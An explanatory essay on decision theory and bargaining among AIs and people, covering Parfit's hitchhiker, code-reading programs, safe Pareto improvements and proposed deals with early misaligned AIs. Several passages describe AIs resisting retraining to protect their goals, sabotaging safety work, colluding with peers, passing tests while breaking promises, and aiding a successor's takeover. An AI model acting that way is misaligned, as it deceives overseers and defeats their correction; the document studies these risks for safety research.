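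A second participant found this extremely unlikely and asked whether greater intelligence doesn't reliably lead agents to cooperate with copies of themselves. Someone replied that a causal agent would rewrite itself to cooperate with copies, and someone else added that it would do so only with copies whose behaviour the rewrite affects. The second participant accepted that convergence would be incomplete but said the same is true of beliefs. People who start with different opinions usually move closer as they see the same evidence, but someone who gives a hypothesis a probability of zero will never come to believe it. Decision theories might similarly fall into classes, with all actual minds ending up in one class. The participant called this a guess about something nobody had studied.

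The comparison with beliefs is weakest in the disputed cases. If two people disagree about how often a predictor is right, they can watch her and count. If they agree that she is never wrong, they learn nothing new from watching a one-boxer leave with $1,000,000 and a two-boxer with $1,000, and they can go on disagreeing about which of the two chose well. Causal, evidential and functional agents would still agree on much in practice. All three would want a successor that takes one box from a predictor who will study the finished program. They would disagree about how the successor should deal with old copies of themselves and with parties that the rewrite can't affect.

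In his research agenda for the Center on Long-Term Risk, DiGiovanni writes in passing that attitudes to decision theory "aren't self-correcting", a point he credits to Cooper and colleagues. He asks how much later AIs' incentives to adopt safer ways of bargaining might depend on the attitudes of earlier AIs and humans, even if nobody locked those attitudes in. The case of the Monday and Wednesday predictors shows one way this could happen, since two AIs with the same goals and evidence would leave different successors.

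An AI could also resist correction by others. *decision theory guarding is sufficient for scheming* applies a familiar argument about goals to decision theories. An AI that wants something beyond its current training, and expects the training to change its goal, has a reason to behave as its trainers wish so that they leave the goal alone. Likewise, an AI that believes a new decision theory would make it worse at achieving its goal has a reason to avoid being trained into it. A causal AI might welcome training to take one box from predictors who have not yet made their forecasts, but resist training to do so with predictors who already have.

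### Leaving the question to the AI's own philosophy

All these agents judge a proposed theory by the one they already have. Wei Dai hopes that an AI could instead judge a theory by argument, as human philosophers do. Someone who believes in CDT can read a case for FDT and be persuaded without first calculating whether being persuaded would have good effects. In 2019 he suggested applying superhuman amounts of computation to philosophy before applying them to any particular decision theory, since any theory that people devise may have flaws that other agents could exploit.

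He compares this to factoring a very large number, where it is easier to look for a method than to do it by hand. He also guesses that an AI with a roughly correct way of doing philosophy would tend to correct its remaining errors, and that this is less true of an AI with a roughly correct decision theory. His evidence is that people don't seem to be moving from the decision theory they use towards the correct one, but may well have a way of doing philosophy that improves itself.

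A commenter asked how anyone could trust an AI to remove its flaws if they couldn't check that it had none. Wei Dai answered that nobody has a formal definition of a flaw in a decision theory, and that any definition might be flawed too. However long researchers searched, they couldn't rule out having missed one. This is a fair reason to work on the method first, but a mistake in it might be just as hard to find.

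Wei Dai thinks bad philosophy by an AI is a serious risk. He worries more about subtler mistakes than about the AI choosing CDT or Son-of-CDT. For example, it might weaken its own bargaining position by simulating a rival for too long.

A commitment meant to guard against errors in an AI's decision theory could itself contain an error. Suppose an AI promises to do whatever a wiser version of its original self would have wanted, and defines "wiser" as better informed but with the same basic rules for assigning probabilities. If the AI later decides that those rules were mistaken, it would still be bound to follow them and couldn't correct the error.

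The participant who compared decision theories to values mentioned a more cautious design. Developers could try to build AIs that avoid acting on decision theories people might reject after reflection, and that help people work out which theories those are. The participant had no opinion on how promising this was. Waiting would be a disadvantage for an AI that starts with CDT, because others could go on copying it and making forecasts while people made up their minds, and Son-of-CDT would treat every forecast made before the rewrite as settled.

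## Whether others can believe an AI's promises

In many deals that would benefit both sides, one side acts first and the other promises to do its part later. By then the second side already has what it wanted, so keeping the promise would only leave it worse off. If the first side expects the second to break the promise, it does nothing and both miss out. Such a promise is therefore credible only if the second side would still keep it when the time came.

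### Parfit's hitchhiker

The philosopher Derek Parfit described the standard case in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), and decision theorists have since raised its stakes. A traveller is stranded in a desert without cash. The driver who stops cares only about money and is a good judge of whether people mean what they say. Driving to town would cost her 40, and the traveller promises to pay her 100 on arrival. If p is her probability that the traveller will pay, she expects to gain

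100p − 40

so she helps only if payment is more than 40 per cent likely.

Suppose the traveller is a causal agent that values rescue at 10,000. Once in town, it would keep the money, because paying would cost it 100 and couldn't affect a drive that had already happened. The driver predicts this and leaves it in the desert. She would leave an evidential agent there too, because once in town it would already know that she had helped, so it would also keep the money. An updateless agent pays, because the policy of paying is worth 9,900 and the policy of keeping the money is worth nothing.

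Even an updateless agent doesn't keep every promise. Suppose that a policy of paying raises the chance of a lift from r₀ to r₁. Paying is the better policy if

(r₁ − r₀) × 10,000 > r₁ × 100

When r₁ is close to 1, the policy has to raise the chance of a lift by only one percentage point. If the lift only saved a long walk, worth 150, the policy would have to raise the chance by about 67 points. An updateless agent would therefore cheat a driver who was too poor a judge of character for its policy to raise the chance by enough. Such a driver would go by how often travellers in general pay. She would take everyone if more than 40 per cent did, but if fewer did, she would leave even the honest travellers behind.

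### Giving the promiser a reason to pay

A penalty or concern for its reputation can make a causal traveller pay. If a court would catch a defaulter half the time, any fine above 200 would be enough. If defaulting would lose the traveller later deals worth 20 each, it pays as long as it expects to lose more than five. As with threats, reputation helps little when dealings are secret, unusually large or known to be the last.

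Like the house buyer who made a bet in Schelling's example, the traveller could bind itself in advance. While still in the desert, it might sign over 100 to a third party who would pay the driver on arrival.

These arrangements are unnecessary if the traveller cares about keeping its word. Suppose it counts a broken promise as a loss of 150. It then pays the 100 by ordinary causal reasoning, since keeping the money would leave it 50 worse off by its own standards. The economist Robert Frank argued in *Passions within Reason* (1988) that guilt and similar emotions make cheating unattractive to people even when nobody would punish it, and that because these emotions are hard to fake, they help others pick trustworthy partners. The philosopher David Gauthier had similarly argued in *Morals by Agreement* (1986) that self-interested people have reason to become "constrained maximisers", who are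 disposed to cooperate with anyone they expect to cooperate in return. His argument requires that others can recognise this disposition well enough.

This kind of honesty could replace a logical decision theory in many of an AI's deals. It even does better in one respect, because an honest AI pays a driver who couldn't tell whether it would. But an AI that counts a broken promise as a loss of 150 can't credibly promise to pay 1,000. An AI that would never break its word has no such limit, but it would also keep a promise that was obtained by fraud or that turned out to hurt other people. It would also have to carry out any threat it had announced, so its developers would want it to avoid making threats.

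### Programs that read each other

Software can make promises in a way that people can't, by letting others read its source code. Suppose two players in a prisoner's dilemma each submit a program, and each program reads the other's source code before choosing a move. Each player gets 2 if both programs cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one program defects, its owner gets 3 and the other player gets nothing.

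A player could submit the program "cooperate if the other program is identical to this one, and otherwise defect". *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) traces this program to papers by McAfee in 1984 and Howard in 1988. If both players submit it, each gets 2. A player who switched to any other program would face defection and get at most 1. In 2004 Moshe Tennenholtz called a pair of programs a "program equilibrium" if neither player could gain by replacing only their own.

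Causal agents can use such programs too, as DiGiovanni noted, because the code that a program reads physically causes its move. Reading code doesn't guarantee cooperation, though. It is also a program equilibrium for both players to submit "always defect", since neither gains by switching alone.

Requiring identical code is also fragile. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that adding a comment to one copy, which doesn't change how it runs, makes the other defect. A sturdier program looks for a proof of what its opponent will do. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) describes one called DupocBot, short for "defect unless proof of cooperation". It searches all proofs up to some maximum length and cooperates only if one shows that the opponent will cooperate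 with it. As long as the proof system proves only true statements, no opponent can exploit DupocBot.

The outcome is harder to see when DupocBot meets a copy of itself, because each copy seems to need a proof that depends on its own decision. Löb's theorem, a result in logic, resolves this circularity. It states that if a system can prove that a statement would be true if it were provable, then the system can prove the statement itself. If there were a short enough proof that both copies cooperate, both would find it and cooperate, which would make the statement true. The system can verify that reasoning, so it can prove that both copies cooperate. An earlier paper by Andrew Critch and others showed that the argument still works for programs with a limited search if the limit is high enough, so both copies cooperate.

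What a program does when it finds no proof matters a great deal. CupodBot reverses DupocBot's rule and cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent will defect. Duclaux and colleagues proved that when the two meet with the same search limit, DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates, which leaves CupodBot's owner with nothing under the payoffs above.

### What reading code cannot guarantee

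All this assumes that each side can see the code that will actually run. Duclaux and colleagues also study programs that receive only partial information about each other. They prove that if both players can always swap in a program that behaves differently but looks the same to the other side, the only stable outcomes are those of the original game, which in the prisoner's dilemma means mutual defection.

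Imperfect inspection can still deter cheating. Suppose a player submits a program that secretly defects, and the other side detects this with probability c and defects in return. The cheat averages c × 1 + (1 − c) × 3 = 3 − 2c, while an honest program gets 2. Cheating does worse than honesty once inspectors catch more than half of the disguised programs. In experiments by Duclaux and colleagues, more transparency also led to more cooperation. They treat this as a warning, because two AIs that developers have set to check each other's work might use the same information to collude.

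Language models can already predict quite well from a simple program's code how it will play a game. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) gave models 239 short programs and asked whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperated. With the programs' names hidden, the best model was right 88 per cent of the time. Models did worse on programs that made random choices. When models wrote programs to play against each other, the models instructed to deceive wrote misleading code but didn't earn much more than their opponents.

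A short program is far easier to check than a large neural network, whose weights nobody can yet read the way a programmer reads code. Testing a network's behaviour is a poor substitute if the network can tell a test from the real situation, because it can then pass every test and still break its promise. Reading the code today also doesn't help if its owner can change it before the promise has to be kept, so the parties would need some way to lock the code, such as having a third party run it.

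A conditional commitment must also be in place before the other side acts. Suppose the driver finds the traveller unconscious, takes them to town and asks for 100 when they wake up. A causal traveller never had a chance to bring about the ride by agreeing to pay. Some defenders of logical decision theories see an advantage here, because a logical agent can cooperate without having prepared. DiGiovanni replies that an agent that has only just started following such a theory needs a separate argument that its decision and the other side's determine each other.

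In the case of AI, this inability to trade with someone who comes later could make people safer. An early misaligned AI might help a more powerful successor take over, hoping for a reward afterwards. Redwood Research's June 2025 essay *Making deals with early schemers* considers this less promising for the AI than a deal with people, because the AI can't agree terms with a successor that doesn't exist yet. A successor that follows causal decision theory would have no reason to reward help it had already received, though one that follows logical decision theory might do so if the early AI could predict it well enough.

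### Whether an AI can believe people

The essay by Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, proposes offering such an early AI a better deal. The AI would admit that it is misaligned, stop sabotaging safety work or report security holes. In return, its developer would donate to a foundation that furthers the AI's interests.

In this deal the AI usually has to act first, so, like the driver, it must decide whether to trust the other side's promise. Suppose confessing would leave it 40 units worse off, perhaps because the developer would then retrain it, and the promised payment is worth 100 units to it. It should confess only if it thinks payment is more than 40 per cent likely. An offer worth 400 units would lower that threshold to 10 per cent, though Redwood Research notes that an implausibly large offer may be less credible.

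AIs have good reasons to doubt such offers. They can't sue, they may not remember the negotiation, and developers control most of what they see. Researchers also routinely test them with invented scenarios. *Strategy stealing argument against AI dealmaking* argues that for any honest offer, a developer could fake one that looks the same to the AI and costs less. A rational developer would therefore always make the fake offer, and an AI that understood this would never believe any offer, even a real one.

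Readers of the argument objected that a convincing fake may cost more than keeping the promise, since models are good at noticing details that don't fit. A developer that expects to make many deals also has a reputation to protect, although a record of paying small sums may not reassure an AI when the stakes are much higher.

Most of the proposed solutions have counterparts in the hitchhiker's case. Redwood Research proposes that the developer pay the foundation, whose trustees would be legally bound to serve the AI's interests as far as the law allows. In *Proposal for making credible commitments to AIs*, Nardo (2025) suggests that the developer sign contracts with several people whom the AI trusts. If the AI does its part, the developer owes each of them money, which they promise to spend as the AI asks. Courts would enforce the contracts but not the personal promises. In the discussion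 that followed, Nardo came to expect, as Frank probably would have, that most of the credibility would come from particular people's habit of keeping their word, and less from legal or cryptographic devices.

Another approach is to mark some statements as reliable. In Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs*, Lukas Finnveden proposes a special string of text that a company would use only when telling a model the truth. The company would filter the string out of users' messages so that nobody else could misuse it. Forethought's *A draft honesty policy for credible communication with AI systems* turns the idea into rules for a company, including regular public reports on compliance. The company would also keep the weights of the models it deploys so that it could later compensate any harmed by a false offer. The policy would still allow invented scenarios in most safety tests but would restrict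 fake deals, which limits what researchers can learn from such experiments.

The most direct solution is to pay the AI at once, in a form that nobody can take back. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* recommends this over long-term promises, since money in an account is worth little to an AI whose owner can seize it. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research and Kyle Fish of Anthropic have tried a small deal like this. According to Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?*, they let Claude 3 Opus object to tasks it disliked and offered to donate up to $4,000 to causes of its choice. The model took the deal more than 75 per cent of the time, and they donated the $4,000. Offering money affected its behaviour no more than offering to take its objections to Fish, who works on model welfare, so the experiment is more useful as an example of keeping a promise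 to an AI than as evidence that payment works.

People would also have more reason to keep promises that continue to benefit them. According to *Beyond Control*, this is why the legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein doubt that a bare right not to be switched off would protect an AI. In their view, any security the right gives the AI comes at humans' expense. A proposal in Lawfare would instead give advanced AIs the right to make contracts, so that both sides would gain from further trade and would lose that trade by cheating.

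### Whether people can believe an AI

The developer also can't be sure the AI will keep its promises. The developer can check some things immediately, such as a working demonstration that the AI can evade a monitor, but it may take years to find out whether the AI did its best on safety research. A promise not to seize power is even harder to check, because the AI could keep it until it saw a good opportunity to break it.

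Redwood Research suggests keeping records and waiting to pay most of the money until the AI's conduct can be judged with better tools. The AI would then have a stake in a future that people still control. But the delay transfers the risk to the AI, which has to trust people for longer. If the work can be divided, the two sides could exchange it for payment in small instalments so that neither ever risked much, but a confession can't be divided.

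Whether an AI keeps a promise depends more on its alternatives than on its decision theory. Suppose an AI values total control at 1,000 and failure at zero, and has a 1 per cent chance of taking over. Trying is worth 10. If people offer it a deal that pays 50 if honoured, and it thinks there is a 30 per cent chance they will honour it, the deal is worth 15, so it accepts. If an upgrade later raises its chance of taking over to 5 per cent, trying is worth 50 and it has a reason to break the deal. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein identifies such shifts in power as a major obstacle to peace between people and AIs, and suggests limiting how fast AI capabilities grow. Redwood Research restricts its proposal to AIs with no more than about a 1 per cent chance of gaining significant control of the future.

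A logical decision theory would do little to make an AI's promises credible. People can't yet tell from a model's weights whether it would keep its word, so its policy on keeping promises has little effect on what they offer it. The theory therefore gives it little reason to keep its word. An AI that valued honesty would do so anyway, but people would need to be able to recognise that it valued honesty before they could rely on its promises.

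It may also be unclear who has made the promise. A model runs as many copies, and the copy that agrees to a deal may not share memories or stable goals with the others. Redwood Research proposes training the model on documents about the agreement. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* observes that a deal completed within a single conversation avoids the problem. Even then, Transformer warns, an offer to buy evidence of past scheming might teach an AI to scheme and save the evidence.

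Some critics oppose any bargaining with AIs. One commenter on Nardo's proposal argued that if prominent researchers felt they owed something to an AI, a manipulative system could exploit that. Another objection, which the *Taxonomy* accepts, is that companies have no authority to negotiate for humanity. This lack of authority is a further reason to prefer small payments now to promises about the distant future.

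### Promises to share the gains of a race

Developers competing to build the most powerful AI could make similar promises to each other. *Law Following AI 3* gives the example of two leading nations that agree not to race and to split the economic gains.

Suppose developers A and B compete for a prize worth 100, which racing may destroy. If neither races, the prize is safe and each has an even chance of winning it. If both race, the prize survives 40 per cent of the time. If only one races, it survives 70 per cent of the time, and when it survives, the racer wins it 80 per cent of the time. The table shows their average payoffs when the winner keeps everything, with A's listed first.

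| | B races | B goes slowly |
|---|---|---|
| A races | 20, 20 | 56, 14 |
| A goes slowly | 14, 56 | 50, 50 |

A and B each do better by racing, whatever the other does. Suppose each promises that, if it wins, it will give half the prize to a rival that went slowly. Let q be A's probability that B would keep this promise. Even if A intends to break its own promise, it can expect 50 + 25q from going slowly alongside B. If q is above 24 per cent, that is more than the 56 A would get by racing. The promise should exclude rivals that raced, because expecting a share after losing would make racing less risky. If B's promise covered A even when A raced, q would have to be above 33 per cent for A to do better by going slowly.

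Even a probability of 24 per cent may be hard to reach, because the winner would be in the traveller's position after reaching town, possibly with no court or rival left that could punish it. A developer that knows it would keep everything if it won has little reason to expect the other to share. *Law Following AI 3* adds that the promise becomes harder to believe if the winner's AI is willing to break the law for its owner.

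The developers might try to build the promise into their AIs and let each other inspect the result. But they would have to reveal closely guarded code, and the AI that ends up controlling the prize may not exist when they make the agreement. They could also disagree about what split is fair and commit themselves to incompatible demands. A simpler option is to exchange stock in each other's companies before anyone has won, though how much that stock is worth would depend on how willing the winner is to obey the courts.

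## Whether incompatible demands can be made less costly

If two AIs can commit to incompatible demands whatever decision theory they follow, it matters how much they lose when this happens. Some proposals try to ensure that an AI gains nothing by demanding too much, without making every disagreement disastrous. Others leave the demands alone and replace the fight that follows with something less harmful.

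### Refusing some of the time

One answer is Yudkowsky's rule for the Ultimatum Game, which is to refuse unfair offers just often enough that the proposer gains nothing by being greedy. *Probabilistic Negotiation*, an essay on the rule, applies it to a demand for 6 out of 10 when an even split is fair, and recommends accepting with a probability just under 5/6. For any larger demand d, the probability is just under 5/d.

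| Demand | Chance of acceptance (just under) | Demander's average | Other party's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 83% | 5 | 3.33 |
| 7 | 71% | 5 | 2.14 |
| 9 | 56% | 5 | 0.56 |

The simpler rule of refusing every unfair demand would leave two agents with nothing if their ideas of fairness differed by a cent, according to Arbital. Under Yudkowsky's rule, someone who honestly believes that 6 is a fair share still gets a deal about five times in six. Yudkowsky proposed the rule after Stuart Armstrong proved that no bargaining solution can always reach an efficient deal without giving the parties a reason to lie about what they want. A rule that gives them no reason to lie must therefore sometimes waste part of what they could have gained.

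The rule needs adjusting when a breakdown means war. If the greedy party loses w on top of the lost deal when a negotiation fails, the other party should accept with a probability just under (5 + w)/(6 + w). With w at 94, it only needs to refuse slightly more than 1 per cent of the time. But each refusal then starts a war, which the refuser has to be willing to fight.

Greedy demands can also become profitable when some responders in the population are more lenient than others. In Arbital's example, a responder accepts a demand for 7 only 70 per cent of the time, so the demander gets 4.90 on average. If more than one responder in fourteen is a "dove" that accepts such demands 90 per cent of the time, demanding 7 from everybody earns more than 5 on average. The other responders would then have to refuse more often to make the demand unprofitable.

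### A ladder of worse offers

Yudkowsky had earlier proposed a way to reach a poorer deal by agreement instead of by lottery, in *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation* (2013). Suppose A and B get 8 each if they fail to agree. A thinks 12 each is fair, while B thinks A should get 11 and B should get 13. If A accepted B's split, others would have a reason to adopt self-serving ideas of fairness. But A can safely accept a deal that gives A 10 and B 11, because B would have got 12 by agreeing to A's split and so gains nothing by holding out. B can safely accept it too, because A gets less than the 11 that B thinks is fair.

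In general, each party prepares a descending list of offers, such as (100, 100), (98, 99) and (96, 98), with its own payoff first. Each step down is less fair to the party making the offer but also worse for the other side. Unless one party's idea of fairness is very skewed, the two lists should meet at an outcome better than no deal.

Armstrong suggested a less wasteful version in the comments, in which each party gets what the other thinks it deserves. A would get 11 and B would get 12, which is better for both than 10 and 11. But neither party's payoff would then depend on its own generosity, so a spiteful party could cut the other's share without losing anything itself. Under Yudkowsky's ladder, a party loses a little by being unfair, which should be enough to restrain one that is only mildly spiteful.

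### Punishing in proportion

The April 2025 essay *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* proposes proportional punishment for superintelligences whose demands overlap. Each side destroys whatever the other takes beyond the share left over for it. It then destroys another half unit for every unit by which its own final share falls short of its claim. If both sides claim c out of 100, and c is more than 50, each ends up with x, where

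x = (100 − c) − ½ × (c − x)

which simplifies to x = 200 − 3c. Claims of 51 still leave each side with 47, but claims of 55 leave 35 and claims of 60 only 20. At about 67 nothing remains. The scheme is therefore cheap only if the two sides guess each other's claims closely.

The extra half unit discourages gambling. Without it, a side that claimed 70 would get the full 70 against a meek rival and still keep 49 against a rival that claimed 51. With the extra penalty on both sides, the gambler ends up with 28 against the rival that claimed 51, and that rival ends up with 9.

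The essay narrows its claim because an AI could gain by yielding to rivals that had committed in ignorance. It now claims only that proportional punishment would keep a small overlap between demands from escalating.

Another reason for optimism, suggested by a commenter, is that refusing a stubborn machine punishes the earlier decision to become stubborn and so deters others from making it. The author thought this might be the better explanation, but it requires whoever makes that decision to have some idea of how others will respond.

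### Safe Pareto improvements

These methods all start with someone's idea of a fair share. In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2022) instead consider people who trust their representatives to negotiate well but can't predict how the bargaining will go. A safe Pareto improvement is a change to the representatives' instructions that leaves nobody worse off, however the representatives would have bargained without it.

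Two countries that would otherwise fight over some territory could tell their representatives to hold a lottery, in which each country's chance of getting the territory equals its chance of winning the war. Neither gives up any bargaining power, and both avoid the harm of fighting. DiGiovanni considers such arrangements unusually robust because the parties don't have to agree on what is fair or change their demands.

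Surrogate goals are one kind of safe Pareto improvement. An agent gives its successor a new dislike of something harmless, hoping that extorters will threaten that instead of something that matters. Caspar Oesterheld proposed the idea in unpublished work in 2016, and Tobias Baumann named it in a 2017 blog post, according to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*.

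The earlier extorter demands 10, threatens a harm of 100 and would spend 5 to carry out the threat. If the victim refuses 20 per cent of the time, the extorter earns an average of 10 − 15 × 0.2 = 7 per threat, and the victim loses 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 100 = 28. Suppose the victim's successor also hates a pattern of lights in an empty field, and refuses threats to display it as often as it refuses threats of real harm. The extorter would spend 4 to display the pattern, so threatening to display it earns 10 − 14 × 0.2 = 7.2, and the extorter switches to that threat. The average loss, judged by the victim's original goals, falls to 8 because the lights do no damage.

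A victim that refused 70 per cent of the time would have deterred the original extorter, but a threat to display the lights would still earn 10 − 14 × 0.7 = 0.2. If the display cost 4.9 instead of 4, the threat would lose money. A threat against the best surrogate is therefore only slightly cheaper to carry out than one against the real target. DiGiovanni adds that the successor doesn't have to acquire a new dislike, as long as others can see that it gives in to both kinds of threat equally often.

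AIs that can read each other's code could instead use renegotiation programs to make incompatible demands less destructive. A renegotiation program follows its original instructions unless the other side's program also renegotiates and their original demands would lead to conflict. Each program then proposes an outcome that is better for both sides than conflict, and they adopt it if their proposals match.

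In DiGiovanni's example, two AIs are negotiating over the values of a successor. A demands a 50 per cent share. B demands 80 per cent and will trigger a doomsday device if A refuses. With their original programs, B triggers the device. With renegotiation programs, they make the same demands, but when these conflict, both propose a struggle for control without doomsday devices. That is still a bad outcome, but both prefer it to B triggering the device.

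### What rational parties would agree to

A party might not choose a change even if it would benefit everyone. DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024) prove in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* that under certain conditions each party would choose to renegotiate. Each party is then guaranteed at least as much as it would get from the efficient deal it likes least.

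*Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining*, a plainer account of the proof, illustrates this with two countries dividing land worth 100. If they fail to agree, they fight a war that leaves each with a payoff of −50. The efficient deal that each country likes least gives all the land to its rival, so each is guaranteed a payoff of at least 0. This guarantee spares them the damage of war but may leave either one without land. It would add nothing in the earlier race over 100 units if either side could in principle take everything, because a breakdown there already left both sides with nothing.

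In the proof, each country can add fallback settlements to its program that give the rival no more than it would have got by conceding completely, so the rival can't gain by provoking a breakdown to reach the fallback. Both countries' lists include the settlement in which each gets 0, so the lists share at least one outcome even if the countries disagree about what is fair. DiGiovanni and colleagues also show that no better outcome is guaranteed. A country has a reason to hold out for its favourite deal if it is confident the rival will accept, even at the risk of ending up with 0.

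The result assumes that the parties choose their programs at the same time, can read them perfectly and know all the payoffs. They must also expect that nobody will bargain harder against them because they offer a fallback, and when two programs seem equally good, they must prefer the one that renegotiates more readily. Each party must also either believe that its choice of program gives almost no evidence about the others' choices, or ignore such evidence, as a causal agent does. The proof therefore covers evidential agents only when they don't think their choices are correlated.

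In 2026 DiGiovanni reported that one of the paper's algorithms needs reworking because it offers the fallback unconditionally, so a rival has little to lose by renegotiating more aggressively. He thinks making the offer conditional would solve this, but had not yet confirmed it.

### Promises that outsiders can check

Surrogate goals and renegotiation programs require the parties to see how an agent makes decisions. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025), in *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, instead study promises that anyone can check afterwards by watching what the parties do, and that courts or reputation could enforce. In one method, a "token game", the players promise to act in a particular way for each combination of moves they might write down, and then write their moves on paper.

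In *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (2026), Sauerberg and Oesterheld apply this to a version of Chicken in which the second driver can also concede. Conceding gives the first driver a payoff of 8 and the second a payoff of 0. The second driver always does better by swerving, so it never concedes in ordinary play. But the drivers can make use of conceding if they also agree on payments.

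| Written on paper | Ordinary payoffs | New payoffs | What the drivers do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dare, Dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 | Crash with probability 5/12, otherwise both swerve |
| Dare, Swerve | 5, 1 | 5, 3 | Second concedes, first pays it 3 |
| Swerve, Dare | 1, 5 | 3, 5 | Second concedes, first pays it 5 |
| Swerve, Swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 | Second concedes, first pays it 4 |

Every new payoff is half the old one plus 2.5, so the incentives stay the same. In both games, daring is better only if the other driver's chance of daring is below one in six. If the drivers play the paper game as they would have played the real one, neither can end up worse off. That assumption is reasonable for expected-utility maximisers but less certain for people, who might dare more readily when the payoff for a crash is −2 instead of −9.

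A third party can help in games where payments between the players aren't enough. The players promise never to crash. If both write "dare", they instead pay the third party an amount that hurts them as much as the crash would have. They sell the right to this payment beforehand and share the proceeds. In one version of Chicken, the payment would be 24. If each player dares one time in six, a buyer would pay up to 24 × 1/36, or about 0.67, for that right. The scheme replaces a physical disaster with a transfer of wealth, but only for players able to make such a payment.

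Sauerberg and Oesterheld also tested several methods on 50,000 random two-player games of each size from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9. Token games with payments produced safe Pareto improvements much more often than earlier methods. But payments tended to make it harder for the players to agree on which improvement to use, because they could now argue over how to divide the gains.

### Why a party might refuse protection

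Disagreement over which improvement to adopt can recreate the original bargaining problem. In the territorial dispute, one country might accept only a lottery weighted by military strength, while the other insists on even odds. DiGiovanni and colleagues propose fallback settlements that partly solve this, because the settlements always overlap.

A harder problem is that protection can encourage larger demands. In the race over 100 units, AIs with accurate beliefs each demand 60 one time in five and average 48. Suppose that renegotiation raises the payoff from a clash from nothing to 30 each. Demanding 60 now has the higher expected payoff whenever the rival's chance of doing the same is below one half, whereas before the threshold was one fifth. If each AI demands 60 half the time, both average 45, which is less than they got without the protection. If they had kept demanding 60 only one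 time in five, the protection would have raised their average to 49.2.

A party may refuse to join a scheme that limits the damage from incompatible demands if it expects the other side to demand more as a result. *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* makes this point against Yudkowsky's ladder with two AIs called Friendly and Clippy. Clippy expects Friendly to back down if a fight is likely, but to demand more if both know that the ladder would spare them the worst outcome. Clippy therefore opts out.

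Friendly could promise to demand no more than it would have if Clippy had opted out, a property DiGiovanni calls participation independence. A stricter condition, foreknowledge independence, requires Friendly to demand only what it would have demanded had it known in advance that Clippy would opt out. If Friendly demands 60 per cent whether or not Clippy opts out, it meets the first condition. It fails the stricter one if it would have demanded only 50 per cent had it known that Clippy would opt out. Researchers haven't settled which condition a rival would insist on. Either would be hard to verify, because Clippy would have to check what Friendly would have done in circumstances that never arose.

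### Commitments that rule the remedy out

DiGiovanni suggests that surrogate goals may work only if an AI adopts them before it makes any other bargaining commitments. An AI that sets its demands first and adopts a surrogate goal later knows that its successor will bear the threats to that goal, so it has less reason to be cautious in its demands.

Well-meant safety rules could also prevent an AI from adopting a surrogate goal. In one example, developers forbid an AI to change its values without human approval. If a war between AIs then killed everyone, no human could approve a surrogate goal, so the AI could never adopt one. Developers could avoid this by making an exception for surrogate goals when nobody is left to ask. They would need to word the exception carefully, since a misaligned AI might try to use it to justify other changes to its values.

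In DiGiovanni's April 2026 research agenda, the Center on Long-Term Risk judges that AIs will probably use safe Pareto improvements by default, but that this is "not overwhelmingly likely". Its main concern is that early AIs, or the people overseeing them, will make crude commitments that rule out these improvements or remove other parties' reasons to accept them. Even without such commitments, AIs might adopt the improvements only after a conflict has begun.

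## What current AI systems say and do in these problems

The early AIs that might make bad binding commitments will probably resemble today's language models. When asked which decision theory is correct, the strongest of these models don't name causal decision theory (CDT). But common training methods can reinforce the behaviour CDT recommends, and in one experiment such training also changed which theory a model endorsed.

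### The 2024 benchmark

In December 2024, Caspar Oesterheld and co-authors published a benchmark, now known as DTBench, of questions about Newcomb-like problems. Some questions test competence and have right and wrong answers. 130 others test attitudes, and each answer to these agrees with EDT only, CDT only, both or neither.

Models that did better on the competence questions were more likely to take one box in Newcomb's problem. The same was true of models that did better on two general measures, the multiple-choice exam MMLU and Chatbot Arena, where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer.

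If that pattern continued, more capable AIs would be less likely to favour CDT. The pattern may arise because stronger models follow the arguments better, or because they have absorbed more of the writing that treats one-boxing as the expected answer. In a 2013 survey of LessWrong, the forum where much of the discussion of FDT took place, one-boxers outnumbered two-boxers by about nine to one. Among professional philosophers surveyed in 2020, however, two-boxing was the most popular answer, at about 39 per cent.

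### Smaller prizes and the smoking lesion

An informal test in early 2026 covered seven models, including Claude Opus 4.5, ChatGPT 5.2 and Gemini 3. All seven took one box. The tester then cut the large prize from $1,000,000 to $1,001, a dollar more than the $1,000 in the transparent box. DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5 switched to taking both boxes, and Gemini 3 became much less confident. Qwen3-Max declined to give a personal answer when asked again.

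Switching to two boxes is consistent with reasoning from principle, although the tester suspected that models that switch were never doing so. With these prizes, EDT recommends one box only if the predictor is right more than 99.95 per cent of the time. DeepSeek assumed 99 per cent, calculated that one box was worth about $990 and both about $1,010, and took both. Grok 4 got the same figures but still took one box, which none of the three main theories would recommend. Claude Opus 4.5 also kept to one box and called the temptation to switch a mistake, but that is correct only if the predictor is almost never wrong.

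The tester also asked about the smoking lesion problem. All six models that answered chose to smoke, though Kimi K2.5 gave that answer with little confidence.

| | Usual prizes | $1,001 prize, 99% accuracy | Smoking lesion |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDT | two boxes | two boxes | smoke |
| EDT | one box | two boxes | abstain |
| FDT | one box | two boxes | smoke |
| Models | one box (7 of 7) | two switched to both boxes | smoke (6 of 6) |

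FDT recommends taking one box and smoking, and some of the models mentioned FDT by name. But an evidential agent that used the tickle defence could give the same two answers. The tester suggested adding Parfit's hitchhiker, which would separate the two theories better because an evidential agent keeps the money once it has reached town.

These problems are also famous and have published solutions, so a model can give a theory's answer without using the theory to make decisions. The tester ran each question only a few times, and the models' stated confidence changed with the wording.

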